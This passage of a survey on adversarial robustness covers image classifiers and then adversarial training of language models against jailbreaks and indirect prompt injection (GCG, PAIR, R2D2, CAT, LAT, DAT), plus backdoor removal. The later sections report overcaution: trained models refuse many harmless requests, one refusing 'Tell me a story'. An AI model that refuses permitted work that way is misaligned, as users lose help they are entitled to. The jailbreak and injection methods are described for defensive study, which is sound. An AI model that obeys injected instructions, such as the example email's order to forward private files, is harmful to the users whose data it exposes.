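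| Five networks, separate random parts | 89 / 45 / 45 | 87 / 62 / 44 |
| Three networks, separate uneven parts | 90 / 21 / 42 | 90 / 51 / 47 |

Tuning improves the single network's accuracy under transfer attacks more than the distributed systems', although Zimmer and Karame say that distributed systems benefit most from tuning. The distributed systems do reach the best compromises, but they start from a better position because splitting the data already helps. With default settings, seven networks trained on the full dataset had 0% accuracy under transfer attacks, while seven trained on separate random parts had 63%, along with 86% clean accuracy and 41% under query attacks. These results are almost as good as those of the tuned system of five networks.

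This also casts doubt on an earlier result from Andreina and colleagues, who used a regression to estimate which choices make distributed systems resist transferred attacks on CIFAR-10. They estimated a gain of 34.5 points from tuning each network's learning rate, momentum and weight decay separately, and found no significant effect from mixing architectures, optimisers or learning-rate schedules. But the tuned networks had trained on separate parts of the data, and the untuned ones on all of it. The regression could not separate the effect of tuning from that of splitting the data, so much of the 34.5 points may come from the split. On FashionMNIST, an easier dataset of clothing pictures, the estimated gain was 0.3 points and not significant, though robust accuracy there was already above 90%.

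Splitting the data lowers clean accuracy because each network sees fewer examples. At the default settings, it was 92% with three random parts and 86% with seven. The tuned distributed systems still have clean accuracy one to four points higher than the adversarially trained network's. The best of them comes within 7 points of that network's accuracy under transfer attacks, but none comes within 20 points under query attacks.

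### Attackers missing from the experiments

*Tuning for Two Adversaries* includes no white-box attack in its main experiments or appendix. The formula for smooth networks applies to white-box attackers too, so such a test would have been a natural check on the theory. Tuning is unlikely to help much against these attacks. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the self-training experiments of Raghunathan and colleagues kept only 0.8% accuracy under a gradient attack at 8/255, and tuning would have to raise that enormously to be useful.

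Even an outsider who cannot run a white-box attack can train better surrogates. All ten surrogates used default settings, including the learning rate of 0.1 at which the target had no transfer robustness. The tuned network may resist them simply because it was trained differently. If an attacker trained surrogates with the settings Zimmer and Karame recommend, printed in their appendix, the surrogates' gradients might align with the target's again. Andreina and colleagues had described transfer attackers as knowing the target's architecture, dataset and hyperparameters, so by their standard the later experiments tested an unusually ill-informed attacker.

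The experiments also test transfer and query attacks separately, but one attacker could try transferred examples first and then use queries on the pictures the network still classifies correctly. A picture would then count as robust only if both attacks failed, as in AutoAttack. The tuned single network's accuracy under the combined attack could be at most 30% and might be far lower, since the pictures that resist transfer need not be the ones that resist queries. The adversarially trained network has accuracies of 69% and 68% against the separate attacks, so if both use the same pictures, its combined accuracy would be at least 37%, which is still above the tuned network's maximum.

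## Attacks the training did not anticipate

An adversarially trained network learns to resist the kind of change its training attack makes. Its robustness may not extend to other changes, even ones a person would find equally harmless. With images, this limitation appears even when the attacker only switches from one norm to another.

### Three budgets that permit different changes

A third common measure, the ℓ1 norm, adds up the sizes of the changes to all the colour values. On CIFAR-10, researchers often combine an ℓ1 budget of 12 with the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. In a picture with 3,072 colour values, each budget permits changes that the other two forbid:

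| Change to the picture | ℓ∞ norm | ℓ2 norm | ℓ1 norm | Permitted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 | ℓ∞ only |
| Four black pixels turn white | 1 | 3.46 | 12 | ℓ1 only |
| One value moves by 10/255, the rest by 1/255 | 0.039 | 0.22 | 12.1 | ℓ2 only |

When an attack can change two values, the ℓ∞ budget forms a square, the ℓ2 budget a circle and the ℓ1 budget a diamond. These shapes overlap heavily if they are about the same size. With 3,072 values, the square becomes a cube whose corners are about 55 times as far from the centre as its faces. The diamond extends furthest in directions where only a few values change, and the cube is narrowest in those directions.

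The linear classifier used earlier to explain the min-max objective shows how protection against one norm can weaken protection against another. An ℓ1 attacker does best to use the whole budget on the input with the largest weight. With weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a margin of 0.8, the prediction flips at an ℓ∞ change of 0.229 or an ℓ1 change of 0.8/2 = 0.4. Dropping the two inputs with smaller weights raises the ℓ∞ limit to 0.3 but lowers the ℓ1 limit to 0.3, because the margin falls to 0.6 while the largest weight is still 2.

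Neural networks show much larger gaps. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for one norm at a time and tested it under all three. Union accuracy is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly under every one of the attacks:

| Norm used in training | Clean (%) | Under ℓ∞ (%) | Under ℓ2 (%) | Under ℓ1 (%) | Union (%) |
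|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| ℓ2 | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
| ℓ1 | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 |

The network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the most common choice, has almost no robustness to ℓ1 attacks. A larger network, a WideResNet-70-16, does little better, with 65.6% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 8.1% under ℓ1 attacks. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ attacks had 29.8% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 0.0% under ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 255.

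### When two kinds of robustness exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that robustness to one kind of attack can rule out robustness to another. They used the two-class distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, in which an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse the many weak features but not the strong one, which usually equals the label. With the numbers used earlier, an ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature but not all 10,000 weak ones, which would take a budget of 600.

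Their first theorem states that no classifier can have an average error below 50% across these two attacks, so no classifier can do better than always giving the same answer. The ℓ∞ attacker can reverse the weak features of an example labelled 1, and the ℓ1 attacker can flip the strong feature of an example labelled −1. In both altered examples, the strong feature now usually points to 1 and the weak ones to −1, and the two examples follow exactly the same distribution. Any answer the classifier gives to such an input is therefore wrong for one of the two attacks.

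A second theorem covers rotations and shifts. Suppose the features form a grid, like pixels, and the attacker can shift the picture by up to three pixels in each direction. The strong feature can end up in any of 49 positions, hidden among weak ones. A classifier can ignore those positions and rely on the remaining weak features, but the ℓ∞ attacker can reverse those features. The average error is again at least 50% minus an amount that shrinks as the number of positions grows.

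Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their distribution is much simpler than real data, and the conflict they measured on CIFAR-10 was milder. With budgets of 4/255 for ℓ∞ and about 7.8 for ℓ1, the network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks kept 71.0% accuracy against them, and the network trained only on ℓ1 attacks kept 66.2% against those. Without any conflict, one network could have kept 66.2% against an attacker free to choose either norm. The best network trained on both norms kept 61.1%, about five points less, while the network trained only on ℓ∞ kept 16.4%.

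Even union accuracy can overstate robustness, because an attacker may combine two kinds of change in one image. A network trained on both ℓ∞ changes and rotations had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one of them, but 56.0% when the attacker could combine a smaller rotation with a smaller ℓ∞ change.

On MNIST, joint training for three norms also led to gradient masking. Most pixels in a digit image are exactly zero, and the network learned to ignore values below the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels past this threshold, but the gradient is zero until they cross it, so PGD has no gradient to follow. The network seemed robust to gradient-based attacks but kept only 52% accuracy when Tramèr and Boneh added attacks that do not use gradients.

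### Training on several norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to train a model against attacks in several norms. Both attack every image once per norm. AVG then trains on all the attacked images, while MAX trains only on the one with the highest loss. A later method, MSD, computes one gradient at each attack step, uses it to try a step for each norm, and keeps the step that gives the highest loss.

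Croce and Hein's method, E-AT, trains each batch on either ℓ1 or ℓ∞ attacks and never on ℓ2 attacks. Resisting ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks does not guarantee resistance to every ℓ2 change of 0.5, as the third change in the first table shows. But a linear classifier that resists two changes also resists every mixture of them, and mixtures of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes include all ℓ2 changes up to about 0.6. Croce and Hein conjectured that this holds approximately for deep networks. They measured 151 seconds per epoch for ℓ∞ training, 160 for E-AT, 306 for MSD and 466 for MAX.

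Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, add a penalty when the network gives different probabilities for the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 versions of the same picture. It applies only to pictures that the network already classifies correctly under one of the attacks, and is meant to preserve that robustness while the network learns to resist the other. RAMP also mixes in the parts of an ordinary training update that point in roughly the same direction as the adversarial one. The results for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 are:

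| Method | Clean (%) | Under ℓ∞ (%) | Under ℓ2 (%) | Under ℓ1 (%) | Union (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 |
| MAX | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 |
| RAMP | 81.2 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 44.6 |

Compared with training for ℓ∞ alone, MAX lowers clean accuracy by 3.6 points and accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks by 2.4 points, but raises accuracy under ℓ1 attacks by 42 points. That is a good trade-off for anyone who expects more than one kind of attack. RAMP scores 0.6 points higher than MAX, which is about the same as the variation between runs.

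An engineer can also fine-tune a network that is already robust to attacks in one norm. Three epochs of E-AT raised the union accuracy of the WideResNet-70-16 from 8.1% to 51.2%, but its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks fell by 11.3 points. Jiang and Singh's method, RAMP, reached 53.3% from the same starting network, compared with 51.6% for E-AT in their own test. On ImageNet, one epoch of RAMP gave a vision transformer 29.1% union accuracy, compared with 23.4% for E-AT, though clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower.

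E-AT works less well when the ℓ2 budget exceeds the range the geometry covers. When trained from scratch with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, it reached 25.5% union accuracy, while MAX reached 35.6%.

More recent gains are modest. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) store several versions of a network's most sensitive layers, and a small router chooses one for each picture. The versions come from a curve of parameter settings that connects an ℓ1-robust network to an ℓ∞-robust one. The method's union accuracy is 2.37 points higher than the best rival's on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 points higher on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The router also gives attackers a new target, because a change to the picture could make the router choose a version that resists that change poorly. Zhang and Wang therefore exclude versions with poor worst-case robustness. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics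 of the weights to Jiang and Singh's framework, and reports the best union accuracy so far at two sets of budgets.

Some published figures are not comparable with these. Wang and colleagues' Generalist++ defines union robustness as the average of the accuracies under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. By that definition, the ℓ2-trained network in the second table would score 48%, although it classifies at most 27.3% of the pictures correctly under both attacks.

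### Rotation, colour, weather and patches

Many harmless-looking changes are large under every norm. Brightening a picture by 0.1 is about three times the ℓ∞ budget, and shifting it by one pixel can completely change the values along every sharp edge. A printed patch that covers 5 by 5 pixels and changes each colour value by 0.5 has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.5, an ℓ2 norm of 4.3 and an ℓ1 norm of 37.5, all far over budget. Researchers have fooled classifiers in the physical world with specially made eyeglass frames and patches on stop signs. People can see these alterations but still recognise the face or the sign.

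*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of six attacks that defenders are not supposed to train on. One uses the ℓ1 norm. The others warp the picture, alter its JPEG encoding, or add fog, snow or a striped noise pattern. Each attack optimises its own settings to fool the network. The snow attack, for example, adjusts the intensity and direction of the snowflakes. A score of 100 means roughly that the network does as well as networks trained against that attack.

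Some results on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with the training budget on the usual scale, are:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Score under ℓ∞ attack | Score on unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, best budget | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ2, best budgets | 68.4 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

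Training against attacks bounded by one norm also helps considerably against other kinds of attack, but raising the ℓ∞ budget beyond 8/255 lowers the score under unforeseen attacks, even though it improves the score under ℓ∞ attacks. Adding ℓ∞ attacks to ℓ2 training doubled the computation and brought almost no benefit. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple edits and uses no adversarial examples, raised an ordinary ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2. That gain is smaller than adversarial training gives, but it came with slightly higher clean accuracy.

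Croce and Hein ran a similar test on CIFAR-10 with eight unforeseen attacks. Average accuracy was 12.2% for an ordinary network, 30.5% for an ℓ∞-trained one and 40.4% for an E-AT network, so training on several norms gives some protection against other attacks. When the attacker could choose the worst of the eight, however, accuracy was only 15.9% for the E-AT network and 2.0% for the ℓ∞-trained one. The ℓ1-trained network did best against patches, with 41.3%, probably because a patch, like an ℓ1 attack, changes a few pixels by a lot. Under adversarial fog, the ordinary network's accuracy of 47.3% was higher than that of any network trained for one or more of the norms.

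Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, studied 21 attacks by fine-tuning an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network on individual attacks for three epochs. Training on norm-bounded attacks improved robustness to most of the other attacks, but training on most of those others tended to reduce robustness to norm-bounded attacks. Overall, the losses outweighed the gains. The fine-tuning itself may have caused some of the losses, since training on one attack that alters individual pixels reduced robustness even to that attack. Their remedy switches between attacks frequently and favours those that have recently helped most.

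### Corruptions without an attacker

Fog, blur and sensor noise can also corrupt images without an attacker. Croce and colleagues reported that adversarial training usually helps with such corruptions on CIFAR-10 but not reliably on ImageNet. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that ℓ∞ training can greatly reduce accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images, especially those with fog or altered contrast.

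The size of the perturbation budget used in training may explain part of the disagreement. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) compared CIFAR-10 networks trained at different budgets and found that small budgets worked best against corruptions. The best average came from a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255.

A network can also be robust to natural corruptions but have almost no robustness to adversarial attacks. Jiang and Singh tested a network that other researchers had designed for natural corruptions. It classified 91.1% of corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 75.5% for their own network. Under the worst of six unforeseen attacks, its accuracy was 0.0% and theirs was 26.1%. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) cites earlier work showing that, for networks trained from scratch, robustness to simulated corruptions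 is only weakly correlated with robustness to natural changes in the data.

### The dispute over realism

The main argument for norm-bounded threat models is that they make robustness measurable. A budget of 8/255 defines exactly which images an attacker may produce, so anyone can rerun an attack, prove a certificate or refute a claimed defence. Researchers needed that precision to show that many early defences relied on masked gradients, and to compare a network from 2017 with one from 2025.

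Broader benchmarks are harder to define because their results depend on the distortion sizes the designers choose. Kang and colleagues found that an ℓ2-trained network seemed to withstand slight warping but failed under stronger warping. Very strong distortions can also confuse people, which raises the same problem as the invalid images that AutoAttack sometimes produces.

Kang and colleagues object that real attackers have no reason to keep their changes small under a norm, and that attackers invent new attacks once a defence is in place. They give the example of online advertisers who alter pixels to get past ad blockers, but they cite a research paper on attacking ad blockers, which is better evidence of what advertisers could do than of what they actually do. Kang and colleagues' results also show that precise measurement can mislead, since the ℓ∞ score kept improving while robustness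 to everything else declined.

The objection also applies outside image classification. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) trained some malware detectors against PGD and others against MalGuise, a search-based attack on such detectors. Training against MalGuise gave no protection from PGD, and training against PGD did not consistently help against MalGuise.

### Evidence from deployed systems

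Public evidence that criminals use gradient-based attacks is scarce. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, working with people from industry, could not identify a real attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats this conclusion for systems that detect network intrusions, but it relies on the same group's work, so it adds little independent evidence. Attackers of these systems usually cannot see or query the model, and the more practical attacks make simple changes that require neither.

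*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real cases, mostly from a public collection maintained by MITRE. In some, academics had attacked production systems without malice, which shows that the attacks can work but not that anyone else wants to use them. In others, the defender could have largely prevented the attack with ordinary security measures. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), based on evaluations of deployed systems, notes that attackers have options besides adversarial examples.

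These reviews can include only attacks that somebody noticed and disclosed. A successful evasion may look like an ordinary classification error, and a company that discovers one has little reason to publicise it. The lack of known cases therefore reflects which attacks are easy to document more than how often they happen.

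## Adversarial training of language models

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for working malware, but a reworded request can still get past the refusal. Adversarial training can make this harder, although the attacker is no longer limited to small changes measured by a norm.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes how adversarial robustness differs between image classifiers and language models. An attacker of an image classifier slightly alters a given picture without changing its correct label, whereas an attacker of a language model can write any prompt and succeeds if the output is harmful. Adversarial training of a language model therefore tries to restrict what the model will output, rather than keep its answer stable under small changes to each input. The harm can also be hijacked behaviour, as when an assistant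 follows instructions that someone planted in a web page it reads.

Text is also harder to search than images. PGD can change a pixel's colour value by 1/255, but it cannot take small steps between tokens because there is nothing halfway between them. Trying every sequence is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 tokens.

### The min-max objective for text

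The objective keeps the min-max form used for images:

min over θ of E [ max over x′ in A(x) of ( log p(h | x′) − log p(s | x′) ) ] + λ · U(θ)

Here x is a harmful request, A(x) is the set of altered versions the attacker may use, h is a harmful response, and s is a safe one, such as a refusal. p is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, assigns to a response. Lowering the first term, the "away" loss, makes the harmful response less likely, and lowering the second, the "toward" loss, makes the safe one more likely. U is the loss on ordinary tasks, and λ is its weight. Without U, a model could achieve a low loss by refusing everything.

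Even an exact solution would leave gaps. The training data usually pair each request with one harmful response, but a model could word such a response in many ways. In practice, the attack also tends to maximise only the probability of h, so the attacker and defender have slightly different objectives.

### Searching over prompts

Mazeika and colleagues' method, R2D2, searches over actual text using GCG, which automatically looks for text that makes a chosen response more likely. A full GCG run on a 7-billion-parameter model took 20 minutes per prompt on one A100, a data-centre chip, so attacking 180 prompts from scratch would take 60 hours.

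R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts and reuses them from one update to the next, an idea that comes from the work on cheaper adversarial training for images. Before each update, it improves eight of them with five search steps. Every 50 updates, it restarts a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. Its loss has three parts:

−log(1 − p(h | x′)) − log p(s | x′) + loss on ordinary conversations

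The safe response s is always the same refusal. Training took 16 hours on eight A100s.

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to Mistral 7B and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base without R2D2. On their test set of harmful requests, GCG's success rate was 69.4% against Zephyr and 6.3% against the R2D2 model. Under PAIR, which rewrites requests automatically, the rates were 59.1% and 47.8%. R2D2 therefore protected mainly against attacks similar to the one used in training.

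The R2D2 model's refusals also depended on the form of the request. When harmful requests were undisguised, Zephyr complied with 84.9% of the self-contained ones and the R2D2 model with 1.3%. For those that referred to an accompanying passage of text, the figures were 87.7% and 50.6%.

The R2D2 model seemed to lose little conversational ability. It scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 6.5 for another chat model built on Mistral 7B. Later tests on harmless requests were much less favourable.

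### Perturbing the embeddings

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can change smoothly. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) attack these numbers instead of the text. Their method, CAT, takes ten gradient steps to find a harmful change to each token's embedding. For the 7-billion-parameter models, they set the maximum change at between 5% and 7.5% of the average embedding's length.

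CAT uses log p(h | x′) as its away loss, which has no lower limit, so training could keep reducing the probability of a harmful response that is already very unlikely. Xhonneux and colleagues found that models with extreme values of this loss stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore set a cut-off, usually at −5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.7%. Below the cut-off, reducing the probability further barely lowers the loss.

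They count 20 forward and backward passes for each CAT attack and 2,570 for each R2D2 attack. Over a whole training run, they count 234,000 passes for CAT and about 166 million for R2D2, roughly 700 times as many. But the R2D2 total assumes 2,000 updates, whereas Mazeika and colleagues report 500, which would reduce the ratio to about 180.

The table shows results before and after CAT. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

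| Model | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 38.9 → 38.3 | 5.76 → 4.64 | 100 → 100 |
| Phi-3-mini | 25 → 5 | 40 → 40 | 69.4 → 67.3 | 8.14 → 7.39 | 97.5 → 65 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5 → 17.5 | 90 → 77.5 | 54.3 → 50.7 | 6.74 → 5.81 | 100 → 100 |

Training on embeddings clearly protects against GCG, which works on real text, but much less against PAIR. Each attack was tested on only 40 harmful requests, so a single request changes the result by 2.5 percentage points.

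A second method, CAPO, needs no data from ordinary tasks. It measures how far training has shifted the model's preference towards the safe response, compared with the original model. If h̃ is that shift, as a difference of log-probabilities, the loss is

( h̃ − 1/(2β) )²

With β = 0.25, the target is a shift of 2, which multiplies the odds of the safe response over the harmful one by about 7.4. The loss rises again beyond this target, which limits how far training pushes the model towards refusal. On Phi-3-mini, CAPO reduced the success rates of GCG, PAIR and a third attack to zero, and the model still answered 90% of harmless requests. A fourth attack succeeded 17.5% of the time after CAPO, compared with 0% after CAT.

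It isn't obvious why this training helps, because the altered embeddings usually match no real text. Xhonneux and colleagues found that fine-tuning without the attacks brought no robustness, so the perturbations matter. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but the p-value of 0.0075 suggests that they compared only four models. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves that, for simplified transformers, training with larger embedding perturbations lowers a bound on the error under attacks on the original input. The proof does not cover full-size language models, though the paper tests a training method derived from it on six of them.

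### Perturbing the activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) alters the activations, the values computed in the model's inner layers. If f is the part of the network before the attacked layer and g is the rest, the attacker changes f(x) to f(x) + δ, and training adjusts the model so that g still produces a safe response. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues expected this to target harmful abilities more directly, since inner layers represent more abstract features than the input does (*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, 2024).

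For jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals), they attacked four layers at once with PGD, each under its own ℓ2 limit. The attack minimised the usual away and toward losses with the harmful and safe responses swapped, so it pushed the model towards a specific harmful response. They combined this with embedding attacks. On Llama3-8B, the results were:

| Measure | Original model (%) | Refusal training alone (%) | With embedding attacks and LAT (%) |
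|---|---|---|---|
| GCG success | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| PAIR success | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |

Refusal training alone accounted for most of the improvement against GCG attacks but made PAIR attacks more successful. The combined method took nine times as much computation as refusal training. On an older model, Llama2-7B, Sheshadri and colleagues measured more than 700 times fewer passes than for R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours, so counting passes exaggerates the practical saving.

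Researchers also used latent adversarial training (LAT) to remove backdoors and to make models forget dangerous knowledge. Ordinary preference training largely failed to remove the backdoors from five models. Adding LAT greatly improved the results in every case, even though the training did not use the backdoor triggers. The forgetting was less secure. After repeated retraining on two examples, models that had forgotten the knowledge without LAT recovered 74.7% of their lost performance on average, compared with 59.9% for those trained with it. The original training had evidently suppressed much of the knowledge without erasing it.

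Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that LAT is hard to tune. Their results depended on the choice of data, layers and perturbation size, and all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### Retests in 2025 and 2026

*MixAT* (2025) reports a stricter test, in which a request counts as defended only if every attack fails. AutoAttack applies the same rule to images. At least one attack still succeeded on 77.5% of requests to the R2D2 model and 70% of requests to a CAT model. The paper's method, also called MixAT, rephrases a harmful request and then perturbs the embeddings of the new wording. On Zephyr 7B, it reduced the success rate to 15%. Adding GCG prompts lowered the rate to 7.5% but required eight times as much computation.

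Results from different papers are hard to compare because the harmful requests and other test settings differ, even when the attack has the same name. For example, *MixAT* reports a 7.5% failure rate for the R2D2 model under PAIR, while *HarmBench* reports 47.8%. Xhonneux and colleagues give 60% in their main results table but 40% in their text.

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) argues that earlier methods search too narrowly. An attack on embeddings searches near a prompt already in the training set, but many ordinary phrasings of the same request lie far from it. Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robust learning needs more data suggests that a small, fixed set of prompts will not cover those phrasings.

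Their method, DAT, generates more prompts with a diffusion language model, which can start with a harmful response and fill in a request likely to produce it. For each harmful behaviour, they generated 1,000 prompts, kept the 16 most effective and trained on them with CAT. The results for Llama3-8B are:

| Training | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) | Success of diffusion-generated prompts (%) | Broken by at least one attack (%) |
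|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39 | 30 | 98 | 100 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 88 | 88 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 94 | 94 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 77 | 77 |
| Diffusion-generated prompts without CAT | 20 | 13 | 23 | 88 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 32 | 36 |

Almost all of DAT's advantage comes from one attack, which generates prompts by the same method that DAT uses in training. Under GCG, DAT does slightly worse than CAT. The diffusion-generated prompts are still a legitimate test, and they show that the older methods missed a large class of requests. But DAT will probably do worse than 36% against attacks that resemble neither part of its training.

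The effectiveness of the extra prompts also mattered. With training adjusted so that the models were equally helpful, the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour gave 78% robustness to diffusion-generated prompts, while the 16 least effective gave 39%. Even a single effective prompt gave 46%.

Other recent work tries to make adversarial training more efficient. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a result by Fu and colleagues that training against added text of one length can protect against added text on the order of that length squared. This would make short attacks, which take less computation, more useful in training. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) tries to reduce the resources needed for training by using low-rank changes, which adjust far fewer numbers than full training does.

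*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a model which always opens with a refusal looks perfectly safe in ordinary tests. Those tests do not show whether it would correct itself after starting an unsafe answer. A model trained only to give a standard refusal may therefore fail to correct itself, and the tests would not detect this.

### Refusing harmless requests

In language models, the accuracy cost of adversarial training appears mainly as refusals of harmless requests. XSTest measures this with safe questions that superficially resemble unsafe ones. *MixAT* gives these results for versions of Zephyr 7B:

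| Training | Broken by at least one attack (%) | XSTest questions answered (%) | Simple harmless requests answered (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 98.8 | 100 | 56.2 |
| R2D2 | 77.5 | 33.6 | 30 | 56.1 |
| CAT | 70 | 50.8 | 97.5 | 54.8 |
| LAT with a KL penalty | 97.5 | 93.2 | 95 | 55.4 |
| LAT with ordinary fine-tuning | 52.5 | 38.4 | 45 | 22.9 |
| MixAT | 15 | 74 | 97.5 | 55.8 |

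R2D2 lost only 0.1 points on MMLU but refused 70% of simple harmless requests. To protect ordinary ability, one of the two forms of LAT penalises departures from the original model's answers on harmless data, but here it gave almost no worst-case protection. The other form, which mixes in ordinary training examples for the same purpose, lowered MMLU below the 25% expected from guessing. LAT is hard to tune, which may partly explain these poor results.

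Xhonneux and colleagues explain that MMLU can miss unnecessary refusals because evaluators usually run it without the chat template, the fixed formatting that marks a user's message in normal use. Adversarially trained models tend to refuse when the template is present. With it, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions and a CAT version of Zephyr refused 217, while the original Zephyr refused none.

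Some refusals depended on grammar instead of meaning. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" Harmful requests in training data are often commands, and the model had apparently learned to treat any command as a warning sign.

Newer methods still make models refuse more harmless questions. DAT reduced the share of XSTest questions that Llama3-8B answered from 66% to 46.4%, while its MMLU score barely changed. On Qwen2.5-14B, the share fell from 74.8% to 46.4%, MMLU fell by 1.6 points and an easy science test by 4.6 points. DAT can be set to refuse less, but Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues report that it then loses its large gain in robustness and is only about as robust as earlier methods when it is nearly as helpful as the original model.

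### Do larger models gain more?

Size alone does not seem to make a language model robust. Mazeika and colleagues compared models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from six families and found no correlation between size and robustness within a family. Robustness varied much more between families than within them, which suggests that training data and methods matter more than size.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compares adversarial training across language models of different sizes. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation, because each example takes longer to process. A larger model is therefore the better choice for engineers short of examples, while a smaller one may be better for those short of computation.

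The paper also compares how attack and defence respond to extra computation. The attacker had the advantage at every model size studied. If a defender doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, an attacker could restore the old success rate by less than doubling the computation spent on the attack. If, for example, the attacker's computation had to grow only with the square root of the defender's, a hundredfold increase in defence would require only a tenfold increase in attack.

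The balance shifted towards the defender as models grew, so the paper suggests that defence could eventually gain the advantage. This is an extrapolation, because no model in the study reached that point. The tasks were also classification problems, such as detecting spam, and the trend may differ for models that write long answers.

Later comparisons do not settle whether larger models are more robust after adversarial training. After DAT, attacks succeeded on 18% of requests to Qwen2.5-14B and 36% of requests to Llama3-8B, but after CAT the rates were 93% and 88%. The models come from different families, so size is not the only difference between them. Nobody has yet fitted a scaling law for jailbreak robustness as detailed as the one for CIFAR-10 networks.

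### Training against injected instructions

Developers of commercial assistants also have to defend against indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user. Google DeepMind describes its work on this problem in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which draws on research into image classifiers and on attacks against models that use external tools.

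A model should usually ignore an injected instruction and complete the user's task rather than refuse. For example, if a user asks for a summary of an email that contains a hidden instruction to forward private files, the model should write the summary and not forward the files. The safe response s in the min-max objective therefore depends on what the user asked for. This makes the problem more like image classification, because the correct output stays the same when the attacker alters part of the input. An assistant that refused to process any document containing instructions would be useless for most office work.

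Evaluations of such training therefore also need to measure how well the model completes the user's task, both when the document contains an attack and when it does not. A low attack success rate means little if the model achieves it by abandoning the task. Closed models are also harder to check independently than open ones, because outsiders without the parameters cannot compute gradients or repeat the training. For both jailbreaks and injected instructions, attackers who adapt to a defence have generally succeeded more often than expected from its original tests.
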